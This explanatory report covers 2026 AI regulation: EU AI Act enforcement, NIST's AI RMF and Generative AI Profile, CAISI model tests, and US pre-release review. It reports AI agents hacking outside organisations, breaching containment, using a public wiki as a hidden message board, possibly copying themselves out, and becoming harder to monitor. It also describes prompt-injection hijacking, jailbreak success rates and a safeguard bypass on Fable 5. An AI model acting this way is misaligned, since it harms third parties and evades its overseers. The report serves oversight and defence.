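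After releasing a model, signatories also have to give some independent evaluators free access for further research. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they can't normally delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

### The Model Report

By the day of release, the developer must send the AI Office a Model Report that describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards. The report must explain in detail why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable and describe the conditions under which they would no longer be acceptable. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators and at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results themselves.

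If the developer isn't ready on 6 September, it can send the full report up to 15 business days later, by 27 September, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The developer must also provide an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The model may therefore be on the market before officials have seen the full evidence. In any case, the Code doesn't make release conditional on the AI Office's approval.

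Signatories must update the report when something seriously weakens their case for the model's safety. If a signatory plans a significant change, such as giving the model new tools, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it normally has to send an update at least every six months. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details.

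### Security and incidents

A stolen model could end up with people who remove its safeguards. Signatories must therefore choose which attackers they will defend against, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. Samwald and colleagues describe such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. Insiders include AI models, which might copy themselves out of the company's systems, so the Code recommends isolating models in sandboxes. A company doesn't have to protect a model this way if the model is less capable than one anyone can already download.

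When a serious incident involves its model, a signatory has to send the AI Office a first report within a fixed number of days after learning of the model's involvement:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model.
- 10 days for a death.
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

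Reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the reporting period. Suppose the imagined developer learns on 11 October that an agent running on its model has broken into a manufacturer's network and copied customer data. The developer has until 16 October to tell the AI Office what happened, who suffered harm, how the model was involved and how it is responding. It can investigate the root cause later, but must send updates at least every four weeks. If it resolves the incident on 1 December, it must submit the final report by 30 January.

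The deadline depends on when the company learns of an incident, so a developer that pays little attention to how people use its model could report late and still meet the deadline. To help prevent this, the Code calls for signatories to monitor their models after release and check sources such as news reports and social media for incidents. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

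### Who signed the Code

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon from the United States, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

Meta, which Euronews calls the notable exception among leading Western developers, refused to sign the Code. In a July 2025 LinkedIn post, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. He also argued that the Code would slow the development and release of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies building on them.

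Kaplan's objection to the measures has some merit, since Article 55 doesn't mention six-monthly updates, five-day deadlines or free access for outside researchers. The argument about legal uncertainty is weaker, because Meta must comply with the Act even if it refuses the Code. Under Article 53 and the matching paragraph of Article 55, Meta has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", with less guidance on what the Commission will accept.

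Companies that signed the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, which should mean less paperwork and more predictable supervision. But they don't get the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, and under the Code's own terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Breaking a commitment in the Code isn't in itself a ground for a fine. Before fining a company, the Commission would have to find that it had infringed the Act or failed to cooperate with an investigation.

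### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Before that, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as still its first choice, with formal powers for cases where they aren't enough.

The Commission's first formal power is to request documents and information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its purpose and deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can also send a request when the Scientific Panel of independent experts, appointed in June 2026, asks for one. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats information requests as the foundation of the system, since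 the AI Office can't judge compliance without knowing how companies trained their models and what the models can do.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Panel. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. Draft procedural rules would extend inspections to the model's parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

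The Commission can then request corrective measures, and a provider that fails to comply with such a request risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 93* page includes three kinds:

- It can tell a provider to comply with Article 53, or with Article 54, which covers representatives in the EU.
- It can require steps to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk.
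- It can have the provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission's power to order compliance under Article 93 doesn't cover Article 55, which sets out the systemic-risk duties. If a company has neglected those duties, the Commission apparently can't just order it to meet them, and has to evaluate the model before requiring the company to reduce a risk. The Commission could still fine the company for the infringement. It could also restrict or recall the model. Article 93 doesn't explicitly require an evaluation for that, though any measure has to be "necessary and appropriate". A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can then make those commitments binding.

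Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For every company with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is €15 million, so the maximum fine is proportionally heavier for small developers. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, it is 15% of turnover.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives four grounds for a fine: infringing the Act, failing to answer an information request properly, ignoring a corrective measure and refusing access for an evaluation. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear the provider's side before fining it. It must also consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and any commitments under the Code. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase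 the fine.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's article for the privacy association IAPP, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, thinks the requests are a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

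Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions concerned how companies protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It contacted those that hadn't published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request before it imposes a fine.

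Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but said the Commission had left out some providers it was already in close contact with. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among them. The Commission was talking to both by 31 July about incidents in which their models had hacked other organisations, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Another incident raised the question of how quickly companies report. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, an article on the Commission's threat to recall models, thinks the date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly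 known of the incident for weeks. The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the incident didn't count as one, OpenAI may not have been required to report it.

On 11 September Regnier said the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so European officials had some direct access to the strongest models.

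In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

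It isn't certain that the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. The Act excludes pre-release research and development, so a provider could argue that Article 55 doesn't apply to an unreleased model.

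But Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's development, and it would be odd if that duty began only after development was over. The Code, which both companies signed, also applies during development. The Commission probably has a good case if a company later released the model or was preparing to, but its case looks much weaker if the company never meant to sell it.

The Commission has meanwhile widened its questions, and the Scientific Panel added some of its own after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, OpenAI and Anthropic had to describe every time a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain how they had changed their risk assessments and security since. Uuk notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that the Commission also wants to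 know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of fines, corrective measures or recalls under these rules. That isn't surprising after four months, since the Commission must gather information and hear the company before imposing a fine. In an open letter described by Uuk, some campaigners and members of the European Parliament call on EU leaders to back the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies report about their training compute and test results, because the most demanding duties rely on the companies' own statements. Information requests don't solve that problem, since the companies also write the answers, although a false or incomplete answer can now lead to a fine.

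## The US guidance and tools for generative AI

The United States has no federal counterpart to Articles 53 and 55. American companies that develop general-purpose models or build products on them can instead use NIST's voluntary guidance and a growing set of federal tests.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). In recent federal documents, an "SI system" is therefore an ordinary AI system, not one that surpasses people at everything.

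### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023, after Congress had asked for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It applies to every kind of AI and to organisations of any size. It divides the work into four functions:

- Govern covers the organisation itself, including its policies, who is responsible for what, and how it deals with suppliers.
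- Map establishes what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong.
- Measure covers testing, before and after the system goes into use.
- Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks. It can reduce a risk, transfer it to someone else, avoid it or accept it.

Suppose a hospital wants software that summarises patients' notes. Under Map, its staff would write down who reads the summaries and what might happen if one left out an allergy. Under Measure, they would count how often summaries leave out allergies. Under Manage, they would decide whether to add a check, restrict the software or drop it. Under Govern, the hospital would have decided in advance who has the authority to drop it.

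NIST divides the functions further into 72 subcategories, each describing a result. Under Measure 2.6, for example, an organisation regularly evaluates a system for safety risks and shows that the remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's tolerance. Under the framework, a trustworthy system should also be valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair.

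The framework is general enough to cover both a bank's model for predicting loan defaults and a chatbot, so it gives little help with problems specific to either. NIST addresses this with profiles, which apply the framework to a particular setting or technology.

### The twelve risks in the Generative AI Profile

NIST published the Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024. It has the same main title as the framework, so catalogues list it as NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

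| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence, often called hallucination |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal information, including facts a model infers about someone |
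| Environmental impacts | Damage from the energy and other resources that models use |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse results for some groups or languages, and output that is too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | People who trust a system too much or too little, or become emotionally attached to it |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and deliberate disinformation on a large scale |
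| Information security | Help for hackers, and attacks on the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults made without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from other companies that nobody has vetted or can trace |

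Two of these matter particularly for reusable models. On homogenization, NIST warns that foundation models can become single points of failure, because a fault in one model passes to every product built on it. On the value chain, it notes that a product may combine so many outside components that nobody can tell which one caused a problem. Wang and colleagues expected courts to have this difficulty with fine-tuned models.

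NIST's list overlaps only partly with the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice. Both include weapons and cyberattacks, and disinformation on NIST's list covers some of what the Code calls harmful manipulation. NIST's list does not include loss of control. NIST included only risks for which it already had evidence in 2024 and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems.

That choice looks worse now that OpenAI and Anthropic models have broken into other organisations. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which covers incidents during training and evaluation. These practices are also voluntary.

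The Profile's section on weapons is also dated. It cites research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine did. NIST recommended continued monitoring because later models might help more, so the finding doesn't show that the models of 2026 are equally limited.

### How NIST writes a suggested action

Most of the Profile consists of numbered suggested actions. For example, GV-1.3-007 is the seventh action under subcategory 1.3 of the Govern function. The other functions use the prefixes MP (Map), MS (Measure) and MG (Manage). GV-1.3-007 begins "Devise a plan to halt development or deployment of a GAI [generative AI] system" and applies to systems that pose unacceptable risk.

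Next to each action, NIST lists the risks it addresses. The risks for GV-1.3-007 are weapons information, information security and information integrity. Under each group of actions, NIST also lists the related kinds of work, such as AI development, deployment or procurement.

There are 212 actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. They cover 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives a figure of more than 400, but that doesn't match the final text and may come from an earlier draft.

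The actions are spread unevenly across the risks. About a third address information integrity, while only four address environmental impacts. This is largely because the public working group that advised NIST concentrated on four topics: governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance. Provenance means records of where content came from and how it has changed, such as watermarks. NIST usually files it under information integrity.

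The actions also vary greatly in how much work they involve, so a company would learn little about how safe its product was by counting the actions it had completed. GV-4.2-001 covers only establishing terms of use and terms of service. MS-2.11-002 recommends measuring a system's performance for different groups of people, and suggests field tests, several statistical measures of fairness, and manual checks on a sample of real output.

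### A bank's customer chatbot

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot that answers customers' questions about fees, cards and disputed payments. The bank pays a developer for access to a general-purpose model and connects the model to the bank's documents, so the chatbot can look up the relevant passage before answering. The chatbot can read a customer's recent transactions, but it can't move money or decide on loans.

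The bank first picks the risks that apply. Confabulation is an obvious one, because the chatbot might invent a fee or give the wrong deadline for disputing a payment. Data privacy matters because the chatbot handles account details. Information security matters too, since an attacker could hide instructions in a document or message that the chatbot reads, which is called prompt injection. Customers may trust the chatbot's answers too much, and it may answer less accurately in Spanish than in English. The bank also depends on a model whose training data it has never seen.

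Environmental impacts and abusive imagery are less pressing for the bank. It could leave most of the testing for weapons knowledge to the developer, but would still want its chatbot to refuse requests for that knowledge.

Before signing the contract, the bank follows GV-6.1-009, which begins "Update and integrate due diligence processes for GAI acquisition". NIST suggests checking a supplier against databases of incidents and vulnerabilities, and arranging continuous monitoring and alerts. The bank therefore looks for past data leaks and asks the developer to give 30 days' notice before changing the model. It also reads the developer's published description of the model, as MG-3.1-005 recommends. If important questions remain, the bank can follow DWT's advice and write a duty to disclose into the contract.

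The bank next follows GV-3.2-003 and sets "criteria for the kinds of queries GAI applications should refuse to respond to". It decides that the chatbot won't give tax or investment advice or discuss another person's account. If a customer reports fraud, the chatbot passes the conversation to a member of staff.

The bank tests its chatbot using MS-2.5-003, "Review and verify sources and citations in GAI system outputs". Staff write 500 questions that the bank's documents answer and have the chatbot cite a passage for each. It gets 20 wrong, an error rate of 4%. In 12 cases it cites an old price list, which the bank can remove. In the other 8 it finds the right passage but misreads it, which is harder to fix. If removing the list corrects all 12 errors, the error rate falls to 1.6%.

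Under MG-4.1-002, the bank monitors the chatbot after launch, particularly for confabulation and for weapons and cyber risks. Staff check 200 random conversations a week. When the developer updates the model, the error rate rises to 5%, so the bank returns to the previous version while it investigates. It can do this only if the developer still offers that version, so the contract should also cover access to earlier versions.

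### How much risk is acceptable

The Profile leaves the bank to decide whether an error rate of 1.6% is good enough. GV-1.3-002 recommends setting minimum thresholds before approving a system, and MG-3.2-009 recommends retraining or retiring models that perform outside the organisation's limits, but the organisation chooses the numbers in both cases. Another bank could follow the same guidance and launch the same chatbot with an error rate of 5%.

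NIST has a good reason to let organizations set their own risk tolerance. If a bank's AI system gives the wrong opening hours, a customer wastes a short walk, but a wrong deadline for disputing a stolen payment could cost the customer thousands of dollars. NIST couldn't choose one figure to suit both. The drawback is that the bank sets the tolerance while its customers bear much of the harm. Signatories of the EU's Code also write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they have to justify them to the AI Office, whereas organizations don't have to justify theirs to NIST.

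Banks, however, have their own regulators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has published a framework for its examiners that covers customer service among other uses of AI. According to OCC (2026), a bank should control AI's contribution to its existing risks, such as operational and credit risk, under the risk management framework it already has. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and the OCC framework doesn't require banks to define a separate risk appetite for it.

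The OCC also advises that controls could be stricter where a failure would do more damage, however sophisticated the technology is. It notes that a simple program authorized to start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The imagined bank should therefore reconsider its controls if it lets the chatbot transfer money, even if the model stays the same.

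The Profile also leaves open which company should carry out an action. NIST acknowledges that actions suited to a developer may not suit a deployer, but it labels the kinds of work involved for each group of actions rather than for each action, and lets organisations decide the rest. The bank may assume that the developer has tested the model against prompt injection, while the developer assumes that the bank will test the finished chatbot. Both could then skip MS-2.7-007, which recommends this kind of test.

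NIST warns that current methods of testing before deployment may be inadequate, or may not match the conditions in which people will use the system. For example, a model that passes a professional licensing exam may still be unreliable in that profession. The bank's 500 questions have the same weakness, because staff wrote them and real customers will ask vaguer and angrier ones.

Nobody certifies that a company has followed the Profile. DWT thinks that companies that follow it may still be able to cite its practices in their defence against claims of negligence, bias or copyright infringement. That gives companies some reason to keep records of what they did.

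### From Biden's order to Trump's action plan

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. NIST published this companion, the Profile, on the last day.

The same order contained the nearest federal equivalent to the EU's compute threshold. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The reports were to cover the companies' training activities, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of adversarial testing.

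The general American threshold was ten times the EU's. The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so it would have counted as posing systemic risk in Europe without triggering a report in the United States. To reach the American threshold, its developer would have had to train it on about 42 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. Unlike the EU's rule, the American one required companies only to disclose what they were doing, not to reduce any risk.

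President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. The Profile remained available as guidance. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a web page saved that month, describes the Profile as only partly a response to the order. The AI RMF was older than the order and didn't depend on it.

Three days later, Trump signed another order, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order gave his advisers 180 days to submit an action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

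The resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the AI RMF but asked NIST to remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The request did not mention the Profile, where these subjects are more prominent. The Profile includes misinformation in its information-integrity risk, lists environmental impacts as a separate risk, and recommends in MP-1.2-001 that the teams measuring risk reflect a range of demographic groups.

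If NIST edited the Profile in the same way, removing the environmental risk would affect only four actions. Misinformation would be harder to separate out, because many of the actions under information integrity also help with fraud, fake images of real people and factual errors, such as a false statement about the bank's fees. A company would want to prevent these problems whatever its politics.

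### Dioptra, ARIA and the AI Technology Evaluation

Dioptra, one of NIST's testing tools, is a free software platform that measures how much a model's performance drops under attack. An attacker might alter the model's input, tamper with its training data, or send it many queries to find out how it works. The tester runs the model normally, repeats the test with the attack, and compares the results.

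Suppose a bank uses a model to read handwritten cheques. It reads 98 out of 100 correctly, but only 71 after an attacker slightly alters the images. A tester can then add a defence and run the same attack again. Dioptra keeps a record of each experiment so that other testers can repeat it. NIST recommends Dioptra in MS-2.3-004 as one example of a purpose-built testing environment.

A model can do well in such tests and still cause problems once people use it. Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a NIST programme that began in 2024, tests applications at three levels. The first checks whether the application can do what its developer claims. In the second, red-teamers try to make it break its rules. In the third, field testing, ordinary people use it under realistic conditions.

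ARIA's pilot used deliberately harmless scenarios. One application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, another planned meals, and a third gave travel advice. The television scenario resembles the bank's problem with account details, since in both cases the chatbot has information it should reveal only to some people. Unlike benchmarks, field tests can show whether people notice errors and act on them. But they take more time and people, so a company could hardly run one for every update.

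NIST added the AI Technology Evaluation platform in July 2026. It will supply exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Exclusive data could help because public benchmark questions and answers often end up in models' training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the test. A model that scores 90% on public questions and 70% on new ones of similar difficulty has probably benefited from seeing the public questions in training.

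The price of secrecy is that outsiders can't easily check whether the questions are fair or the expected answers correct.

### CAISI's tests of advanced models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests the most advanced models. NIST set it up under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and it was renamed CAISI in June 2025. After the order on vocabulary, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name NIST, NSA and CISA use.

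In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Early access lets testers report problems while a developer can still fix them, but under these agreements the developer decided whether to release the model. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has since expanded the government's role in reviewing the strongest models before release.

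CAISI can test open-weight models without an agreement because it can download them. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them on 19 benchmarks with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The benchmarks covered the models' abilities, cost, security and tendency to repeat the Chinese government's political narratives.

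One security test measured how often agents were hijacked, meaning that while doing a harmless task for a user, such as dealing with emails, they followed malicious instructions planted in the material. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

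In another test, CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

The difference in ability was smaller, though it was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance, although DeepSeek was known for low prices.

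The hijacking result is probably the most useful for a company choosing a model. The imagined bank would be exposed to this kind of attack if it gave its chatbot access to customers' emails. The jailbreak result also matters for ordinary products, but it is less useful for judging the risk from determined criminals. A better refusal rate might not stop them, because they can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards through fine-tuning.

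The evaluation also had a political purpose. Under the Action Plan, CAISI was to study whether Chinese models aligned with the Communist Party's talking points, and it published the results as a comparison between two countries. This purpose affected which models and questions CAISI chose, but it is not a reason to dismiss the measurements. The results cover models from 2025, so a bank can't use them alone to decide whether to adopt a newer one.

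CAISI is also working on how to measure uplift, the difference between what people can do with AI and what they can do without it. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). If 30% of one group completed a difficult laboratory task using only a search engine, and 45% of a similar group did so with a model's help, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. Uplift is more relevant to the concern about weapons than a model's score on a biology exam, since someone who already has the same information elsewhere gains little from the model.

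### Monitoring and incidents after deployment

In the bank's example, testing has to continue after launch because the developer may change the model, customers may ask unexpected questions, and attackers may find new methods. The Profile contains several actions for this continued testing, and in 2026 NIST published a separate report, AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

After launch, as before it, the developer of a model and the bank that uses it each know things the other does not. If the model gives a bank customer the wrong deadline, the developer may never learn of it. Action MS-4.2-002 recommends evaluating a system in real-world use, and GV-4.3-002 lists details that an incident report should record, such as the date, the system and the people affected. Neither action requires the bank to send that report to the developer or the government.

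NIST has started to work on this gap. On 14 May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, following a request in the Action Plan. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) announced the resulting report and listed future work. NIST plans to update its guidelines on responding to cyber incidents and to look at new resources for model developers. It also wants to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility, a question the Profile had left largely to them.

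### A successor to the AI RMF

The AI RMF kept its old name for some time after the rest of NIST's vocabulary changed. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated on 30 September 2026, still listed the framework, along with a concept note for a new profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. NIST was therefore still building on the 2023 framework.

In a notice dated 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" as the successor to the AI RMF and asked for public comments. The picture accompanying the notice names Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so the draft seems to keep the four functions. NIST may change the draft after the comments. The Profile's 212 actions have numbers that refer to AI RMF subcategories, so NIST would also have to revise the Profile if the final version reorganised those subcategories.

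## US pre-release review and state laws

NIST's guidance and CAISI's testing agreements left developers to decide whether to release their models. In June 2026 the federal government began to influence that decision directly, first by order and then by request, although Congress had passed no law on the subject. California and New York have passed laws that resemble the EU's rules but are lighter.

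### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Much of the order concerns defending computer networks. Section 3, which deals with new AI models, gave officials 60 days to build a test and a procedure for using it.

According to the order's text on the White House website, the classified test measures "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", and a model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers, the military and CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks.

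A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would therefore not be covered. The order doesn't use training compute as a criterion either. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier can calculate before training that the model will exceed the EU's threshold, but it can't work out whether the model will meet the American one, because officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) draws the same contrast with the EU's public criteria.

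A voluntary framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Early access is meant to let a power company, for example, find and repair flaws in its own software before attackers have the same model.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October, the government's access could start on 2 August, two months before the public launch. An unsigned draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

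Unlike Article 55 of the AI Act, the order doesn't require developers to assess risks, reduce them or report incidents, and it contains no fines for developers that don't take part. Section 3 also rules out reading the order as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to an analysis in the online law journal Just Security, the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, since the order relies on no statute that would allow it, and courts would probably stop any attempt.

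### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different law, on export controls, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

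The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

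Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reports that the abilities involved were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. Officials seem to have been less worried about those vulnerabilities than about someone soon finding a more serious bypass. That is a better reason for acting quickly, but it is hard for outsiders to judge because the government published neither its order nor its evidence.

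The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about specific customers in China. It had never used one to cut off every foreigner from a product that had not needed a licence until then.

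Anthropic and the government then negotiated for more than two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

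*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that set out the settlement's conditions. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

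### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed to the request, opened a limited preview on 26 June and shared the list of participants with the government. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, the company objected that this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who could use them, including those who defend networks.

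CAISI then ran more tests, and on 7 July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls a "green light". The general release followed on 9 July, so the delay for most users was about two weeks, less than the 30 days in the order. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing the talks with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as a "collaborative back and forth".

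### A framework that only some companies have seen

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was ready by the deadline. The administration would not publish it, although the order classifies only the test and its threshold. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," the official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

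The next day officials went through the text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from unnamed people briefed on that meeting. By their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, a covered frontier model has to be closed, state of the art and a risk to national security, but the framework doesn't clearly define either of the last two terms. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs, and even the developer's employees have limited access. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models.

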